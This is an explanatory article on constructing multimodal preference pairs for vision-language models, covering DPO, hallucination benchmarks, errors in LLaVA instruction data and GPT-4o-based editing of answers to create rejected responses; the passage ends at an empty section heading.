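# Building multimodal preference data from open instruction datasets: changing the image, the instruction or the response, and what goes wrong

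## What a preference pair contains and how a model learns from it

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a large language model uses those features and the user's instruction to produce a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once a model can follow instructions, developers often train it further on preference pairs. Each pair holds two items for the same task, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Researchers build many such pairs automatically from open instruction datasets, which are published collections of images, instructions and reference answers.

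Instruction datasets are used before preference training. Models are usually pretrained on a large number of image-text pairs and then given supervised fine-tuning on instruction data, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*. LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in most of the early experiments in this field, was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs and then 665,000 instruction examples, according to Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *MDPO*. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the reference answer, token by token, given the image and the instruction. It includes no examples of wrong answers marked as wrong, and Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that the lack of such examples is why instruction-tuned models hallucinate.

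Hallucination means content in a response that the image does not support. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user shows LLaVA a road with no car on it and asks whether there is a car. The model answers that a car is driving on the road. The words "car" and "road" often occur together in the language model's training text, and Wu and colleagues attribute the error to the model relying on that association instead of the image. Such errors were common in the models of 2023. Yu and colleagues had people check responses to 146 test items, and the checkers found hallucinations in 61.0% of LLaVA-1.5's responses and 45.9% of those from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time.

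A preference pair adds the wrong answer that an instruction example lacks. Asking people to choose the better of two responses sampled from a model is expensive, and it may not work well for long descriptions. Yu and colleagues saw that annotators usually could not agree on a ranking when each response had its own merits and mistakes. They had annotators correct the hallucinated passages instead, which gave clean pairs for about 1,400 prompts. In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) got 30,000 pairs by having the language model GPT-4o write errors into the answers of an instruction dataset.

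Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, call this second route construction, as opposed to ranking. Ranking needs a judge to compare finished responses, whereas the order of a constructed pair is known because one response is a corrected or corrupted copy of the other. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, add that two sampled responses may both be wrong about the image, and a model that learns to favour one of them may learn little about matching text to picture. They therefore keep the dataset's answer as the chosen response and create only the rejected one, so the quality of the label depends on the quality of that answer.

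### Three kinds of pair

Wadhawan and colleagues give an example with a photograph of four planes, the question "How many planes are visible in the image?" and the reference answer "There are four planes visible in the image." The rejected response changes "four" to "six". This is a response-contrast pair, which has one image, one instruction and two responses. The same photograph can also yield an image-contrast pair, which has two images, one instruction and one response, or an instruction-contrast pair, which has one image, two instructions and one response. Wu and colleagues build all three from each dataset item by editing its objects, attributes and relations. The last two rows below apply their idea to the planes.

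| Kind of pair | What stays the same | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-contrast | The photograph and the question about planes | "There are four planes" | "There are six planes" |
| Image-contrast | The question and the answer "There are four planes" | The original photograph | The photograph with two planes erased |
| Instruction-contrast | The photograph and the answer "There are four planes" | "How many planes are visible?" | "How many boats are visible?" |

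In all of these cases, training works on the probability that the model assigns to a response; the model does not produce images or questions. With a response-contrast pair, training compares the probabilities of two different responses to the same input. With an image-contrast pair, it compares the probabilities of the same response given two different images. For example, "There are four planes" should be more likely given a photograph of four planes than a photograph of two. An instruction-contrast pair also keeps the response the same but changes the question.

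A model may learn from response-contrast pairs without using the image, which is the reason for building other kinds of pairs as well. If rejected responses tend to differ from chosen ones in wording, the model can tell them apart by wording alone. When the response is the same on both sides of a pair, the label can only depend on a difference in the image or the instruction. Wang and colleagues designed their image-contrast pairs on this principle.

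Response-contrast pairs can also be better or worse made. Yu and colleagues write the difference between two responses as a sum,

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n ,$$

where $Y_p$ is the difference that matters (here, the right count), $Y_s$ is a shallow regularity that happens to go with the label, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. A model that fits $Y_s$ has learned a surface cue. Variation of the $Y_n$ sort does not mislead the model in any one direction, but it means that the model needs more pairs. Wadhawan and colleagues show what this looks like for the four planes. One bad rejected response gives the count as seven and then adds a remark about white trails behind the planes, so that length alone could give it away. Another reads "Five planes can be seen in the image", which gets the number wrong and recasts the sentence as well. The version with only "six" is a hard negative, a rejected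 item that closely resembles the chosen one but is wrong on a point that matters.

### Two uses of a damaged image

Many papers in this field blur, crop or add noise to images, and it is easy to mistake what the damage is for.

Zhou and colleagues add noise to a photograph to provoke a wrong response. They run the model on the noisy version and keep the text it produces. In their illustration, the response so far has mentioned a knife and the correct next word is "plate". With a suitable amount of noise, the model gives "fork" a higher probability. With still more noise, the most likely word becomes "pixel", because the noise is now the most noticeable thing in the picture. In the planes example, noise might lead the model to write "There are six planes". That sentence becomes the rejected item, and the noisy photograph is used only to produce it.

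In other work the damaged image is itself the rejected item. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (June 2026) adds 500 steps of diffusion noise to the original image and uses the result as the rejected image. Amirloo and colleagues give 500 steps as the default for the noise that Zhou and colleagues use to provoke wrong responses, so the same noisy image could serve in either role. *PEA-DPO* (2026) compares rejected images made by masking 30% of the picture in blocks, rotating it, cropping it or turning it entirely black. Wu and colleagues use their altered images as rejected images in one pair and, in one of their two training sets, also as inputs that elicit wrong responses from a model for another pair.

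How much to damage an image depends on its use. Zhou and colleagues want the photograph to stay easily recognisable to a person, so that the errors come from the model's learned associations. A rejected image, however, has to lose the evidence for the answer. If a person can still count four planes through the noise, "There are four planes" is still true of the damaged photograph, and it is wrong to label that image as rejected.

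In the first use, Zhou and colleagues' formula computes the probability of the provoked response given the noisy image, whereas Amirloo and colleagues' version computes it given the clean image. Only Amirloo and colleagues' version strictly uses a response-contrast pair.

### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed for text-only models. Before it, developers trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. DPO pursues the same objective with a single loss computed directly on the pairs. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss on one pair is

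$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

For a vision-language model, the prompt $x$ is the image and the instruction together. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole response, and its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference between the logarithms of the two fractions, and the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which DPO uses as the probability that the chosen response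 is the better one. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

Suppose that the reference model gives "There are four planes" a log-probability of −20 and "There are six planes" one of −24. After some training the values are −19 and −27. The chosen response has gone up by 1 and the rejected one has gone down by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside the sigmoid is

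$$0.1 \times \big[(-19+20) - (-27+24)\big] = 0.1 \times [1-(-3)] = 0.4 .$$

This number is the reward margin. The sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60, and the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model must move from the reference model before the loss becomes small. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change in log-probabilities would give a margin of 2 and a loss of only 0.13, leaving little loss to reduce by moving further. In the reinforcement-learning objective from which DPO is derived, $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO has no separate penalty term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is instead built into the loss through the reference model.

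Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient, which gives the direction in which each training step moves the model. A step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to $\beta$ times the sigmoid of the negative margin. In the planes example, the sigmoid part of the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.40. If the margin were −0.4, with the pair in the wrong order, it would be 0.60, so pairs that the model gets wrong count for more. When they left out the weighting, the text-only model could degenerate.

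The loss depends only on differences between log-probabilities, so it does not determine whether either response becomes more or less likely. If the two log-probabilities had moved to −22 and −30, both responses would have become less likely, but the margin would still be 0.4 and the loss still 0.51. Wang and colleagues report that the chosen response often does become less likely in multimodal DPO, and they add a term to the loss to prevent this.

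A positive margin does not guarantee the right answer either. If a model starts at −24 for "four" and −20 for "six", and ends at −22 and −21, the margin is 0.3, but "six" is still the more likely response. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, counts this pair as a success. It measures the direction in which training has moved the model, so a model can do well on it while still answering some questions wrong.

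### Why the normalising term disappears

The loss looks simple because one awkward quantity has dropped out. The reinforcement-learning objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues rearrange it to express the reward of a response through the trained and reference models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

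$Z(x)$ is the normalising term, or partition function, which makes the probabilities of all responses add up to one. It sums over every response the model could give to the prompt, so computing it is infeasible.

DPO does not need it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that one response beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Subtracting the reward of $y_l$ from that of $y_w$ gives

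$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. If the term happened to be 7 for the question about the planes, the rewards would be 7.1 for "four" and 6.7 for "six", and the difference would be 0.4 as before. Any other value would do as well.

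The cancellation requires both responses to have the same prompt, including the image. Response-contrast pairs meet this condition. In image-contrast and instruction-contrast pairs, the prompts differ, so the terms may not cancel. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) raises this objection for image-contrast pairs, and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) still finds the problem difficult to quantify.

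### On-policy and off-policy responses

The DPO formula works with any two responses, from any source. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, both come from the reference model and people then label them. Such responses are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained would be likely to produce them. Responses it would be unlikely to produce, typically because another model or a person wrote them, are called off-policy, though the difference is a matter of degree.

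When people reuse public preference data, the reference model in the loss may not resemble the model that wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues anticipated this problem, and when the original model is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to narrow the gap. Amirloo and colleagues observe a similar mismatch in most multimodal datasets, whose responses do not come from the model that later trains on them. One dataset in their survey, VLFeedback, draws its responses from 12 different models. Even responses sampled from the model being trained go out of date as training changes it. Online methods deal with this by sampling new responses during training.

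An answer that GPT-4o has edited is off-policy, though it may be close to something the model being trained would have written. If that model tends to say "five" when shown the four planes, a pair that rejects "six" is correct but targets a mistake the model was not making. Amirloo and colleagues raise a related worry about rejected responses that make no sense. The model presumably gives them a low probability already, so it would learn little from them through DPO. For text-only models, Wang and colleagues cite several methods that sample preference data on-policy and do better than off-policy DPO.

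### The benchmarks

Most results in this field are hallucination rates, and many of them go back to CHAIR, a measure that Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised for image captions. It compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects known to be in the picture, and it has two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

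The object-level score is $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ and the response-level score is $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$; lower is better for both. One of Rohrbach and colleagues' captions describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the caption's three objects is false, so it scores 0.33 at object level and 1 at response level. The original captions were single sentences, but researchers now run the measure on much longer text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) evaluates detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, and a single false object gives the whole response a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ of 1. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of everyday object from the COCO image collection and checks only whether they are present, so "There are six planes" would get a perfect score on the photograph of four planes.

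Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of COCO images. Yu and colleagues gave it eight differently worded prompts to make the results more stable, and Wang and colleagues ran it on 300 instances.

AMBER has a writing task and a question task. In the writing task, the model describes 1,000 images with detailed object annotations. The scores include a variant of CHAIR, as well as object coverage, which is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. Coverage is measured because a model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects. According to Wu and colleagues, the question task has 15,220 yes-or-no questions. They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

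POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) also uses yes-or-no questions, all about whether a particular object is in the image. Half the questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy.

MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions in eight categories. One category is counting, so the benchmark can catch an error about the number of planes. GPT-4 compares each response with a human answer and a list of objects in the image, scores it from 0 to 6 and decides whether it contains a hallucination. Yu and colleagues found these decisions unreliable because the benchmark's written annotations are incomplete, so they had people judge the responses for hallucinations instead.

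## Choosing the instruction data and checking the answers kept as chosen

If a preference pair keeps a dataset's answer as the chosen response, any error in that answer carries over into the pair. Many preference sets draw on the same source. Amirloo and colleagues list three, LLaVA-RLHF, NLF and POVID, that take their prompts from LLaVA-Instruct-150K. Zhou and colleagues, who built POVID, also took 17,000 randomly selected answers from LLaVA-Instruct-150K and assumed that these were the better responses in their pairs.

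### How LLaVA's instruction data was made

LLaVA-Instruct-150K has 158,000 examples based on COCO photographs: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 accepted only text at the time, so they replaced each photograph with several captions and a list of objects with their bounding-box coordinates. They wrote a few examples by hand and asked for answers in the tone of someone looking at the picture.

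In their own example, the captions describe people loading luggage into a vehicle in an underground car park. Two of the captions call the vehicle an SUV and a third calls it a van. GPT-4's description places three people on the left, in the middle and on the right, all packing together. The boxes could supply the positions, but not what each person is doing. When captions and boxes leave something out, a text-only model has to omit it or guess, and a request for a detailed description encourages guessing.

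The larger LLaVA 665K mixture, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, put together for LLaVA-1.5, adds academic datasets to these examples:

| Part of the mixture | Examples | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 158,000 | Conversation, description or reasoning |
| VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA | 164,000 | A word or phrase |
| RefCOCO, Visual Genome | 134,000 | A region description or box coordinates |
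| OCRVQA | 80,000 | A word or phrase, often read from the image |
| A-OKVQA | 66,000 | The letter of a multiple-choice option |
| ShareGPT | 40,000 | Text-only conversation |
| TextCaps | 22,000 | A one-sentence caption |

About a quarter of the mixture was therefore written without access to the images. That quarter also contains most of the long answers about images, which give an editor the most details to change.

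### How many of the answers are false

In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to count the errors. They split LLaVA-Instruct's answers into sentences and extracted the objects, relations and attributes. They used an object detector, GroundingDINO, to check for the objects, and BLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, to check the relations and attributes. By this count, 28.1% of sentences mentioned an object not in the image, 36.0% contained a false relation and 33.7% a false attribute. The rates were similar for a set of 3,500 examples made for another early model, MiniGPT-4.

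HalluciDoctor's percentages are estimates from automatic judges. If the detector misses a small traffic light, a true sentence about it counts as false. *CLOSE* (2026) illustrates how far off such counts can be. In captions by the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the official CHAIR script flagged 440 hallucinated objects. Eighty came from the word "orange" used as a colour, and 44 more from words not used as nouns. Of the 440 objects, only 99 were judged absent in at least one of two passes over the images, and 58 in both. HalluciDoctor uses a different method, so its percentages can't be corrected by the same proportion, but they still need a wide margin of error.

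Some of the errors are real. *To See is to Believe* (2023) gives examples of incorrect question-answer pairs from LLaVA's data. Yu, Li and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 separately on the original answers and on a cleaned version. On 500 annotated test images, 35.0% of its sentences mentioned an object absent from the image after training on the original data, compared with 19.6% after training on the cleaned data.

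Liu and colleagues are less worried in the LLaVA-1.5 paper. They write that the detailed descriptions may contain a small amount of hallucinated content, though they do not count it. They found that hallucination fell markedly when they raised the resolution of the input images. They argue that a model learns to hallucinate when its training answers include details too fine for it to see. This matters for preference pairs too. If one of four planes is a speck that disappears when the image is resized, "There are four planes" is true of the photograph, but the model cannot check it.

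### Newer instruction sets

Later sets are often much larger. The developers of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) gathered 22 million instruction examples from many existing datasets and curated them for balanced coverage of captions, charts, mathematics, text reading, counting and other tasks. Balanced coverage is little evidence that a given answer is true, and an answer copied from an older dataset keeps any errors it had.

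Other developers have changed who writes the answers or how they filter them. *To See is to Believe* used GPT-4V to write answers from both the image and its object boxes. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (Gou, Yang et al., 2025) reviews several other controls. Molmo's developers paid people to write a million image captions, which is expensive. The Eagle-2 and InternVL2.5 teams filter by rules, which can catch repetition or low image resolution but not a fluent answer that is wrong about the image.

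The small dataset in *Instruction Mining From Images* (Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. Kasoura and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write both questions and answers from images, and kept the 10,000 items that scored highest on a reward model. The reward model is built on DeBERTa-v3, a text encoder, and their description of the pipeline does not mention giving it the image, so a high score may mean only that the answer reads well. Few questions about diagrams and infographics survived the filter. Kasoura and colleagues think this may be because the generator writes worse questions for complex images.

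### What a false answer does to a preference pair

Suppose the photograph shows four planes but the dataset's answer is "There are six planes". An editor that works only from the text has to change the number to create the rejected response. If it writes "four", the rejected response is true and the chosen one false, so the label is reversed and training teaches the model the wrong count. If it writes "five", both responses are wrong and the pair teaches a preference between two errors. Yu, Li and colleagues found an answer in LLaVA's data in which people have gathered to fly kites, although in the picture they are sitting and watching. An editor asked to change the activity could easily write the true version as the rejected response.

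The expected share of reversed pairs is a product of three numbers:

$$r = e \times h \times t ,$$

where $e$ is the share of reference answers with a false detail, $h$ is the chance that the edit changes that detail, and $t$ is the chance that the replacement is true. Suppose that one answer in ten has a false detail, half the edits hit it, and one replacement in five happens to be right. Then 1% of pairs are reversed. Yes-or-no questions are much worse. The editor can only swap one answer for the other, so $h$ and $t$ are both 1 and every false reference produces a reversed pair. HalluciDoctor's percentages cannot stand in for $e$, because they count sentences and a single answer may contain several.

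DPO gives more weight to pairs with a negative margin, so reversed pairs gain influence during training. If the correct pairs teach the model to count better, its margin on a reversed pair becomes negative, and that pair pushes the model toward the wrong answer more strongly than it did at the start.

A false detail does less harm if the edit leaves it unchanged. The tokens before the first change are the same in both responses and follow the same text, so their terms in the loss cancel exactly. If the first sentence of a description mentions traffic lights that aren't in the image and the edit comes in the third sentence, the pair does not directly train the model to mention traffic lights. Matching tokens after the edit follow different text, so their terms cancel only approximately.

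Image-contrast pairs lack this protection because every token of the response counts, including the false ones. Such a pair can make the model more likely to say "traffic lights" when shown the original photograph, even when neither image has any.

### Selection by type of task

Wadhawan and colleagues built VaPR from the 665K mixture, whose answers they treat as high-quality. Their filters therefore select examples by task type and do not test whether an answer is true. About 270,000 examples passed, and the team used 30,000 of them.

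They dropped text-only conversations, which cannot teach a model anything about images. They also dropped multiple-choice and bounding-box questions, arguing that such simple responses provide too little signal about mismatches between image and text. If "B" is changed to "C", for example, the incorrect description appears only in the list of options. They excluded questions about text in the image because earlier work had attributed progress in reading text mainly to higher resolution and finer visual perception.

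They kept yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes, counts and positions, and expanded the answers into sentences better suited to preference training. "Yes, there is a dog on the sofa" states what the model has to check, while "Yes" alone does not. The expansion should only restate the question, because any added detail would be an unchecked claim.

VaPR also sampled equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, because "yes" answers dominate the original data and vision-language models tend to say "yes" too often. If 80% of the chosen answers in a preference set began with "Yes", their edited versions would mostly begin with "No", and a model could get most pairs right by favouring "Yes" without looking at the image. After training on VaPR, the models said "yes" less often on NaturalBench, a benchmark of paired questions and images. Some answered "no" more often than "yes", most clearly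 the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

Wadhawan and colleagues sort the remaining questions into ten types by keyword, and the type determines what kind of error the editor is asked to write. "How many planes are visible?" contains "many", so it goes to counting. A question that matches several types, such as one about the colour of an object on the left, goes to a mixed type called referential VQA, and one that matches none goes to the object type. Keyword matching takes little compute, but it is crude. "What is left on the plate?" contains the spatial keyword "left", so the editor could be told to change a position even though the question isn't about one.

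Counting questions make up the largest share of the final set, at 16.7%. Object, colour, spatial, existence and referential questions make up 13.3% each, captions 6.7%, and size, background and general reasoning 3.3% each. Sampling uniformly from the 270,000 examples would have let the most common types of question dominate.

The drawback is that no pair directly corrects a misread sign, a misplaced box or a wrong option letter. Some improvement may still carry over. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 16.8 to 20.6 on ConTextual, a test of reasoning about text in images, and Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the gain to better perception in general. Its score on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, barely changed, from 35.4 to 35.7.

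*Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) excludes less. It turns some multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the options, and it includes charts, documents and text reading.

### Checking answers before use

Checking the answers can catch errors that remain after selecting data by task. HalluciDoctor breaks an answer into small claims and has ChatGPT write a question about each. Three vision-language models answer the questions from the image. ChatGPT then removes any claim that agrees too little with their answers and repairs the sentence. By the same automatic measure as before, the share of sentences with false objects fell from 28.1% to 8.3%, with false relations from 36.0% to 20.7%, and with false attributes from 33.7% to 17.1%. Cleaned answers are therefore safer to use as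 chosen, though the relations they describe remain doubtful.

Discarding suspicious answers may be simpler than repairing them. Gou and colleagues took 100,000 examples from the 665K mixture and had GPT-4o replace 60% of the answers with wrong ones. A LLaVA-style model fine-tuned on the result averaged 39.1 across 11 benchmarks, against 59.3 for one trained only on 40,000 clean examples. They then asked fine-tuned models whether each response in a half-corrupted set was correct, and used the models' answers to score the responses. With these scores, they could recover a quarter of the clean examples with a precision above 0.9. In a set of 100,000, that would be 12,500 good answers and fewer than 1,400 bad ones. VaPR needed only 30,000 of 270,000 eligible examples, so it could have lost three quarters of its good answers and still had enough.

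However, errors planted by GPT-4o may be easier to catch than natural ones. Yu, Li and colleagues trace many hallucinations in LLaVA's data to objects that often occur together. A checking model may have learned the same associations and so miss these errors.

In *Evian*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) give each answer three separate scores from 1 to 5, for whether its visual description fits the image, whether its inferences follow, and whether its outside facts are true. They tested the method on 50,000 cleaned answers and 250,000 with planted errors. A randomly chosen clean answer outscored one with planted errors about 86% of the time.

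Their average score is a poor guide for picking chosen responses, though. An answer without inferences or outside facts gets 2 on both the reasoning and outside facts scales, so a correct "There are four planes" averages (2 + 2 + 5)/3 = 3.0, about where the damaged answers cluster. An answer that contradicts the image but reasons well and states correct facts could get (5 + 5 + 2)/3 = 4.0. The visual consistency score alone is more useful than the average.

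Wang, Liao and colleagues use the dataset's answer as a reference for checking responses, not as the chosen response. They sample several responses from vision-language models, some from noisy or blurred images, and have a model revise them. A verifier then compares each response with the reference. To pass, a response must imply the reference, include all its critical details, not contradict it and follow the instruction. Responses that pass are used as chosen and the rest as rejected. The method produced 89,000 pairs, with chosen responses closer to what the model would write itself.

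Responses are still judged against the reference, which the procedure never checks separately. If the reference wrongly gives six planes and a sampled response correctly gives four, the response fails. The verifier also sees the image and might catch the error, but its criteria favour agreement with the reference. Wang, Liao and colleagues treat an item as hard when no response passes, and they try it again with improved models. Items that fail again go to a third round, in which the reviser sees the reference. False references are likely to collect among these hard items, and the third round then steers responses towards them. Checking the hard items' references against their images would be worthwhile.

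### Shared images and terms of use

The images in LLaVA-Instruct, CHAIR, Object HalBench and POPE all come from COCO. A preference pair about the objects in a photograph may therefore teach the model the answer to a test question about the same photograph. Liu and colleagues mark LLaVA-1.5's scores on VQAv2 and GQA to show that the model had trained on images from those datasets, but they don't mark its POPE scores.

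Yu, Li and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on images that were not in LLaVA-Instruct. Others can do the same by comparing COCO image IDs and removing any matches. Comparing split names is not enough, because COCO moved many validation images into its training split in 2017. Even without shared images, a COCO benchmark covers the same everyday scenes and object types as the pairs, so a gain on it may not extend to other kinds of images.

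A single pair built from public data may combine a photograph, a question from an academic dataset and an answer from a commercial model, each with its own terms of reuse. Anyone who plans to publish pairs from the 665K mixture needs to check the licence of every component.

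## Writing errors into the correct answer

Each reference answer worth keeping needs a wrong counterpart. The cheapest way to get one is to have a language model copy the answer and change something in it. Wadhawan and colleagues spent about $300 on GPT-4o to make VaPR's 30,000 pairs, or about one cent per pair. It is harder to make the copy false for its image without leaving other signs of the edit.

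### The editing procedure

VaPR uses GPT-4o to write errors into the correct answer, giving it the instruction, the reference answer and a prompt written for that type of question, but not the image. Wadhawan and colleagues chose a text-only editor because they consider language models more reliable at understanding text than vision-language models are at understanding images and text together. Leaving out the image does no harm for a counting question, because if "four" is the right number of planes, "six" must be wrong.

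Under the counting prompt, GPT-4o must change every count in the answer and nothing else, apart from small adjustments for grammar. The new numbers must be realistic for the objects, and GPT-4o must list them separately so that a script can check them. More general prompts often produced changes unrelated to the question or made the answer longer.

In longer answers, related counts need to change together. In one of the paper's examples, the reference mentions four people near a truck, three in front of it and one in the background. The edited version has six people, five of them in front. If only the first number had changed, the total would no longer match the parts, and a reader could spot the error without seeing the image.

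The table shows how edits of "There are four planes visible in the image" can succeed or fail. The first three edits come from VaPR's illustrations, with the second shortened. The others show further ways an edit can fail.

| Edited response | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "There are six planes visible in the image." | Good: only the count differs, and the question asks for the count |
| "There are seven planes visible, each leaving a white trail." | Wrong count, but longer |
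| "Five planes can be seen in the image." | Wrong count, but reworded throughout |
| "There are several planes visible in the image." | Vaguer than the reference, but still true |
| "There are four aircraft visible in the image." | A synonym, so nothing is wrong with it |
| "There are four boats visible in the image." | Probably false, but it doesn't answer the question, so a model could reject it without the image |

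A script can catch some of these failures by comparing lengths or counting changed words. It can't easily tell that "aircraft" isn't an error, so someone has to read a sample. Wadhawan and colleagues drew 500 pairs from across the ten question types and showed each pair, with its image, to three annotators, who judged whether the rejected response was a hard negative or too similar to the chosen one. The annotators passed 97% of the pairs. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.86.

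If the 3% fault rate holds across the dataset, about 900 of the 30,000 pairs are faulty. The true number could be higher, because the annotators included the paper's authors and knew which response was supposed to be wrong. They also judged only the rejected response, so they could pass a pair whose reference answer was false too.

Some of the published examples are debatable. One question is about the weather, and in the reference answer it is rainy, with people sheltering from pouring rain. The rejected response changes only the pouring rain to a light drizzle, so its main answer, that the weather is rainy, is still correct. In a long description of a jet on display, the editor moved a truck from "on the left side of the road" to "far from the right side of the road", which may well be the same place. That description has plenty of other errors, so the pair is still usable, but the truck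 edit adds nothing useful.

### What kinds of error to write

For POVID, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4V write errors into their 17,000 LLaVA-Instruct answers, giving it the image as well as the text. They suggested three kinds of error for captions: an object that often appears in such scenes but is missing from this one, a false relation between objects or a wrong number of them, and a false attribute such as a colour. They asked for a caption that was highly confusing but kept the same main meaning.

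Co-occurring objects are attractive errors to add because vision-language models often hallucinate them, but they are also where a text-only editor is most likely to fail. If an answer describes a plate and a fork and the editor adds a knife, the photograph may contain a knife that the answer didn't mention, which would make the "error" true. GPT-4V can check the image, although it can also misread it. Changing a count, such as the number of planes in a group, is safer because only one number is correct.

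For reasoning questions, the prompt has GPT-4V set out the correct answer as a reason followed by a result, then write a second version with errors in the reason. GPT-4V changes the result only if the false reason would lead to a different one. A rejected response can therefore reach the correct result for a wrong reason, and a check of final answers would miss the error.

Zhou and colleagues combined these edits with responses provoked by noisy images. Using both sources of errors reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucinated object, as measured by CHAIR, from 66.8% to 31.8%. Using only one source reduced it to 50.4% or 39.6%, depending on the source.

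A later experiment casts some doubt on the special value of co-occurring objects. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called HALVA. Google's Gemini wrote most of the correct answers from Visual Genome images and their region descriptions, and was instructed not to add anything new. The answers did not come from an instruction dataset. A language model then made false versions of them. In about 9,000 descriptions, it replaced objects with others from a list of things that often appear alongside them. In another 11,000, it chose its own replacements of a similar kind, such as one animal for another.

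Sarkar and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set separately. Its response-level CHAIR score fell from 50.0 to 45.0 with the co-occurring objects and to 39.6 with the replacements of a similar kind. The second set was somewhat larger, and the training settings had been tuned on all the data together, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results give no reason to restrict edits to objects that usually appear together.

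Neither set improved the model's answers to AMBER's yes-or-no questions. The F1 score was 74.7 before training and 74.1 after training on both sets. It rose to 83.4 when the team added about 1,500 yes-or-no questions with the answers reversed. Training on errors in descriptions evidently did little to help the model answer direct questions, so a developer who wants to improve both descriptions and answers needs both kinds of pairs.

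### Stopping the editor from repeating itself

An editor that can choose any error tends to repeat the same one. If every wrong colour in a dataset were yellow, a model trained on it could learn to avoid the word "yellow" and ignore the image. For colours, counts and captions, Wadhawan and colleagues therefore keep a penalty list of the replacements GPT-4o has used most, and update it after every ten edits. Other question types, such as those about objects and sizes, produced varied errors without a penalty list.

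In one example, the reference describes a subway train as orange, blue and silver, and the penalty list contains ten colours, including black. An edit to "pink, black, white" fails the check, while "pink, turquoise, and white" passes. GPT-4o retries once after a failure. If the retry also fails, the item goes back into the pool and is tried later with a different list.

Captions need an extra step because they contain many details. GPT-4o first lists each visual element with the phrase that describes it and the type of detail, such as colour, number or position. The script picks between half and three quarters of these elements at random, and GPT-4o changes only those. For captions, the penalty list applies to types of detail, so that the errors aren't all about colour.

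### Giving both answers the same style

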